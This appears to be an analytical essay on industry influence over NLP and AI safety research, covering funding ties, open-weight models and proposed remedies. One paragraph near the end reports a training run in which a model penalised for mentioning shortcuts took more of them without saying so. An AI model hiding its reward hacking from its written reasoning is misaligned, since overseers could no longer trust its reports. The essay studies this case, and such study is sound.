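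The poll fits the other evidence in two ways. Most academic respondents saw company influence as a problem for the whole field, and the CVs, acknowledgements and model survey all show company ties among people at universities. Respondents also expected companies to dominate citations, and company-funded papers and company-made models were already heavily cited. The sources can't be combined into one figure for the size of the influence, because a past grant, a funded paper and the use of a company's model are different kinds of tie.

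### Have open-weight models changed this?

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and modify it. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and researchers send it questions through a paid interface. The company can change or withdraw a closed model in the middle of a project, but it can't take back an open-weight model that a laboratory has already downloaded. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or studies how they work inside.

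NLP researchers use open-weight models a great deal. Meta's Llama was the most common model family in the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, followed by OpenAI's closed GPT models. They also found that papers about such models rose from 5.8% of those accepted at the annual meeting in 2022 to 59.5% in 2024. They identified these papers by keywords in titles and abstracts, so the increase partly reflects fashions in wording, but a tenfold rise is hard to explain by that alone. A larger share of the field now works on models made by companies, whether or not researchers can download them.

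Two large studies of science as a whole seem to conflict on whether the use of open-weight models is growing. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025, about 80% of them in computer science. Among papers that used or adapted an AI model, the open-weight share fell from 95.8% to 91.8%. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles up to June 2026 and found that open-weight use rose to 44.0% of papers that used a single model family.

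The difference probably comes from which models each study counted. Trišović and Sivaloganathan included older language models such as Google's BERT, as well as image and biology models, and nearly all of these are downloadable. Dunivin looked at large language models, where closed products had an early lead. Both trends can be true, because closed chatbots made AI use less open overall and open-weight rivals have since regained some of the chatbot share.

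Trišović and Sivaloganathan also found that papers with company co-authors became less common after 2022, while the use of company models grew. In computer science, the company share fell from 19.2% to 9.1%. That is far below the third or more that other counts find at ACL venues. Nearly half of the study's computer science papers also lack data on the authors' countries, so missing affiliations may exaggerate the fall. But if the trend is real, counting company co-authors will become a less reliable way to measure company involvement every year.

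Company gifts of computing credit could push researchers towards closed models. Papers that acknowledged such credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely to work with an open-weight model, after adjustment for funding, field and year. Some of that is true almost by definition, since OpenAI credits pay for OpenAI's models. The gap also shrank to 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance, among papers with complete country data. (Trišović and Sivaloganathan disclose that they received Microsoft funding and OpenAI credits themselves.)

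Researchers also have a career reason to use the largest models they can get. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) found that papers using larger models appear in higher-impact journals and gather more citations. This is only a correlation, but it may still influence which models ambitious doctoral students choose. Few universities can train a large model themselves.

Open-weight models have given researchers more control over the models they use, but companies still decide which models exist. The main change is which companies do so. Dunivin attributes the recent growth in open-weight use to Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen and those from DeepSeek, while use of Llama and of models from the French company Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers but accounted for 44% of the increase in open-weight use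 since 2023. A laboratory that built its work on Llama can keep its copy indefinitely, but it has to wait for Meta, Alibaba or another developer to release something better.

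## Whether company ties bias research, and what follows for AI safety

A company can fund a paper without affecting its results, and its funding can determine the topic of a paper whose results are accurate. That researchers have ties to companies, that these ties change what they find, and that the ties change which questions the field asks are therefore three separate claims. The evidence that NLP researchers have ties is strong, but most of the evidence on the effects of such ties comes from other fields.

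Bosten and Kleinberg count every paper with a company author as having a conflict of interest. By their definition, people have a conflict if others rely on their judgement and they have an interest that tends to make it less reliable. A judge whose sister is on trial has a conflict even if the verdict is fair, so counting a paper this way doesn't imply that it is biased. Bosten and Kleinberg take no position on whether conflicts have harmed NLP. Their count is broad, since they classify a Google employee's paper on Finnish grammar the same way as that employee's evaluation of a Google model.

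Aitken and colleagues are similarly careful about corporate capture, meaning company influence that changes what researchers study or report. They found that researchers rely heavily on company models, but they say this doesn't prove capture. Proof would require knowing what researchers would have studied, or how they would have discussed their results, without the companies. They suggest comparing periods or subfields with more and less company involvement. But companies expanded in NLP while deep learning was transforming it, so either could explain a change in topics. Comparing subfields is also difficult because companies tend to enter those that already look promising.

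Bosten and Kleinberg's proposal to follow individual researchers before and after they join a company seems better. Comparing them with similar researchers who stayed at universities would help separate the effect of the job from general trends. Even then, some people may take company jobs because their interests have already changed.

### Evidence from medicine and nutrition

Drug research has the best evidence on whether funding affects findings. Most trial reports name their funders, and trials in the same area often have similar designs, so company-funded trials are fairly easy to compare with others. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 studies that made such comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, their results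 were much the same as those of earlier reviews.

In the 2012 version of the Cochrane review, company-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely as independent ones to report a positive outcome (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. At that ratio, if half of independent trials had positive outcomes, about 66% of company-funded trials would.

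The company-funded studies did not score worse on other measures of quality, such as risk of bias. One possible explanation is that their authors drew conclusions the data didn't justify, which a check of the methods alone would miss. Companies may also prefer to test drugs they already expect to work. The pattern isn't universal. Of eleven studies of surgical research, five found a link between company funding and positive results and six did not.

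The effect seems to be larger in research on drinks. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when manufacturers had paid for the whole study than when they had paid nothing. None of the 16 intervention studies funded only by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others. If funding made no difference, the chance of all seven being among those 19 would be less than 1%.

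### Hidden ties in social media research

Social media research is a closer comparison for NLP because technology companies also control the systems academics study. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They counted only ties within each journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

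They found ties for 49% of the articles, but readers could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 8% had a company employee as an author, so an affiliation count would have missed most of the ties. (The team disclosed some of its own, including a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 and Microsoft support for a research centre to which two members belong.)

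The 49% covers ties of very different strengths. Past collaboration was the most common type, so a professor who had written one paper with a Microsoft employee would count even without company funding. The search also missed a lot of funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs and found that public records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

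Editors and reviewers had ties too. Of the papers with an academic editor, 35% had an editor with a recent company tie, and none of the published papers disclosed it. About 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named had ties. From these figures, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five was free of company ties among its authors, editor and reviewers. That estimate is less reliable than the 49%, because the researchers had to assume anonymous reviewers have ties about as often as named ones.

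Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that company ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. One would expect this if companies preferred research that blames users rather than products. But the researchers can't tell whether the ties changed people's interests or whether companies supported people whose interests already suited them. They also did not test whether researchers with ties reached different conclusions about the same question.

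### How influence could work without fraud

For the field as a whole, it may not matter much whether companies change researchers' minds or fund those whose work already suits them. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe how "industrial selection" can skew a literature even if every scientist is honest. Companies fund people whose methods tend to give results that favour the company, and those people then publish more, get promoted and become editors. This happened in heart research, where drug companies supported scientists whose methods made anti-arrhythmic drugs look safe and effective.

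Companies can also publish selectively, and researchers can make choices that favour one result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that two sets of Meta studies used different statistical standards. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a *p*-value below 0.1. (A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.) A joint project between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election used a stricter threshold and corrected for testing many outcomes at once. It found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform, with a *p*-value of 0.015. The correction raised the *p*-value to 0.076, so the researchers treated the result as not significant, though it would have passed the well-being study's threshold.

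The stricter standard is better, so this example counts against the well-being study and not the election project. It is also a single comparison chosen by critics, so it shows how a bias could arise but not how often one does.

### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies took out advertisements in more than 400 newspapers promising to help protect public health. They also set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council had spent more than $130 million on outside research, which produced nearly 2,600 papers. A lot of this was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. The people who controlled the funding, often lawyers, rejected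 proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive. They also funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' money can serve the same purposes as the tobacco industry's, by improving the companies' image, giving them influence over universities, steering the questions scientists ask and helping them find sympathetic academics. Their most direct evidence is leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff about papers on certain topics. They don't claim that the companies intend to distort research. The tobacco industry's intentions became clear only when lawsuits forced it to release its files, and there was no comparable archive for technology companies.

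They also looked at computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of those with known funding sources who had published on AI ethics, 58% (19 of 33) had received money from a large technology company. The share was the same among all professors working on AI (48 of 83), so the companies seem to have been funding AI research in general rather than targeting their potential critics.

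The analogy has other weaknesses, some of which Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge. It is easy to show that cigarettes kill people, whereas the harms of software are harder to measure and come with large benefits. They also say they chose tobacco partly for readers' "negative gut reaction". The comparison is most useful for showing how funding can distort a research agenda. The Council's money did so partly by paying for worthwhile work on other subjects, and a well-meaning company could do the same by accident.

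### The case for company involvement

NLP research has benefited from company involvement. Google's BERT became a basis for work across the field, and a company and a university worked together on RoBERTa, an improved version. Aitken and colleagues cite research showing that professors with industry funding publish more, though companies may just prefer to fund productive professors. Bosten and Kleinberg cite an Italian study in which output rose with industry funding up to a point, after which the benefit disappeared. Even Bak-Coleman and colleagues, in their 2025 article, reject a complete separation between companies and universities, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps turn their ideas into products.

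NLP also differs from drug research in ways that should make some kinds of bias less likely. A drug trial usually asks whether the sponsor's product works, while many NLP papers have no result that their sponsor would obviously prefer. Other researchers can rerun an experiment cheaply if the code and model are public, which is rarely possible with a clinical trial. Technology companies also compete, so one company's researchers have a reason to expose flaws in another's system. (That can produce bias too. Abdalla and Abdalla note that Google dismissed criticism from a campaign group because its rival Oracle had funded the group.)

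These differences are less reassuring when a paper evaluates a commercial model. The developer has a clear interest in the result, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the experiment if the model is closed. Company-affiliated papers are also less likely to release code. The medical evidence therefore applies best to product evaluations and much less to work such as a new parsing algorithm. It doesn't justify assuming that company-funded NLP papers are 1.32 times as likely to be favourable.

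### What independence requires in safety research

Product evaluations are a large part of AI safety research, so independence matters more there than in most of NLP. To evaluate a product independently, researchers need to choose their own questions, get access to the product, find funding that its developer doesn't control, and publish without the developer's permission. A researcher can easily have some of these and lack others.

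A paper can look entirely independent in a count of affiliations or funding and still depend on the company it examines. Suppose a professor with a public grant wants to test whether a closed chatbot gives more dangerous advice in very long conversations. The professor chose the question, has never taken company money and can publish freely. But the experiment has to go through the developer's paid interface, and the developer could close the account or replace the model before anyone repeats the work. Only the developer has the records showing how often real users have such long conversations.

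Social media researchers have already had this problem. X told some of them to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. Every experimental design in the 2020 election project needed Meta's approval, and the project's outside observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta also took 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms during the study. The researchers did not disclose these measures when they published, so reviewers could not take them into account.

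### Who does safety research?

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 383 safety and reliability papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with 795 from six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. The sample leaves out every other institution, so these counts don't show what share of all safety research companies do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities, even though the data omitted about 13,000 citations to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper.

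Companies concentrated on aligning and testing models, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. After adjustment for each institution's share of the authors, the universities had 2.3 times as many generative AI papers as the companies, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 to 8) and nearly six times as many on medical uses (53 to 9). Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to commercial incentives. That is plausible, but the universities also neglected these subjects. Only 6% of university papers dealt with the high-risk uses and problems that Strauss and colleagues searched for, compared with 4% of company papers.

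More AI safety research now appears at ordinary conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 0.8% of the 2,182 safety papers used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% used audits. Restricted access probably explains some but not all of this scarcity, since audits were about twelve times as common in AI ethics papers, whose authors also have to deal with closed systems.

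Silva coded titles and abstracts, not authors' employers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, but they studied whether safety and ethics researchers work together, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one group. There seems to be no published count of company ties among safety papers at ACL venues. Bosten and Kleinberg have released their affiliation data, so it would not be hard to produce one by matching those data to a list of safety papers.

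### What company researchers can and can't publish

Scientists at technology companies usually sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Strauss and colleagues found that the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Outsiders can't tell how much of the unpublished work is about safety, or whether the results were embarrassing.

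Yet company staff can study things that outsiders can't, and they sometimes publish unflattering results. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which it had accidentally exposed a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but this didn't show that it took fewer, because the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Other developers could make the same mistake, and a university researcher with access only to the finished model would probably not have discovered it.

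Google probably risked little by publishing this. It cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so the result supports its existing policy. A better test of openness would be whether companies publish results that threaten a product launch, which a list of published papers can't show.

### What the proposed remedies would protect

Most remedies NLP researchers have proposed would make funding more visible but would do less to improve access or the freedom to publish.

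| Remedy | Choice of question | Access to the model | Funding | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database of financial ties | No | No | Makes it visible | No |
| Public computing | Yes | Open-weight models only | Reduces the need for company money | No |
| Funding labels on papers | No | No | Makes it visible | No |
| Conflict-of-interest checkbox | No | No | Makes it visible if published | No |
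| Legal protection for testers | Partly | Protects access they already have | No | Yes, against legal threats |

Abdalla and colleagues want a central database of financial ties between authors and companies. This would be the most useful of the disclosure proposals, because it could cover grants that never appear in a paper and would let researchers test whether ties affect results. Aitken and colleagues would require authors to list all their funders and would put a public, private or mixed funding label beside each paper in the ACL Anthology. Labels would be easy to add and see, but they wouldn't show a professor's past consulting or dependence on a company for access.

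Which papers a label marks depends heavily on how it defines industry ties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts an asterisk beside references published by a for-profit AI company or with a majority of authors from one. Even if this rule covered every kind of company, it would mark only about half of the industry-affiliated papers in Aitken and colleagues' sample, because company authors were not a majority on the rest. It would also miss university papers funded by companies.

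Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a simpler measure, a checkbox or short statement about conflicts of interest at submission. VentureBeat reported that NeurIPS began requiring authors to state financial conflicts in 2020, so the idea is practical. But the ACL's ethics policy already requires authors to disclose conflicts in confidence, so a new checkbox would help readers only if the answers were public. The social media study also suggests that many authors would tick "none" when they shouldn't. It would help if the form named the relevant ties and years, and if answers were occasionally checked against public records.

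Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that disclosure is enough. They prefer "sequestration", ending or sharply reducing financial relationships with companies. This looks unrealistic for NLP as a whole while most papers build on company models, but it would be easier to apply to a small group who evaluate commercial systems.

Public computing, which Abdalla and colleagues also recommend, would protect researchers' choice of questions more directly. A university group could train its own models or run large open-weight ones without asking a company for credits, though it still couldn't inspect a closed model. Aitken and colleagues suggest that conferences also reserve places for papers by researchers with little computing power and for papers that don't set a new benchmark record. That could make it less risky to work on questions that don't interest companies.

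The most relevant proposal for access and publication is a legal safe harbour, which would protect outside testers from being sued for good-faith research. Strauss and colleagues would combine legal protection with a requirement that companies share records of how their high-risk systems behave in use. Approved academics would get limited samples, auditors would see more under non-disclosure agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would get some protection from liability for what they shared, much as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions.

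A safe harbour alone would not give anyone new access, because a company could still close an account or refuse to share its records. The auditors in Strauss and colleagues' scheme would see more than the academics but have less freedom to publish. If only auditors can see the most important evidence, their agreements need to let them report serious dangers without the developer's approval.
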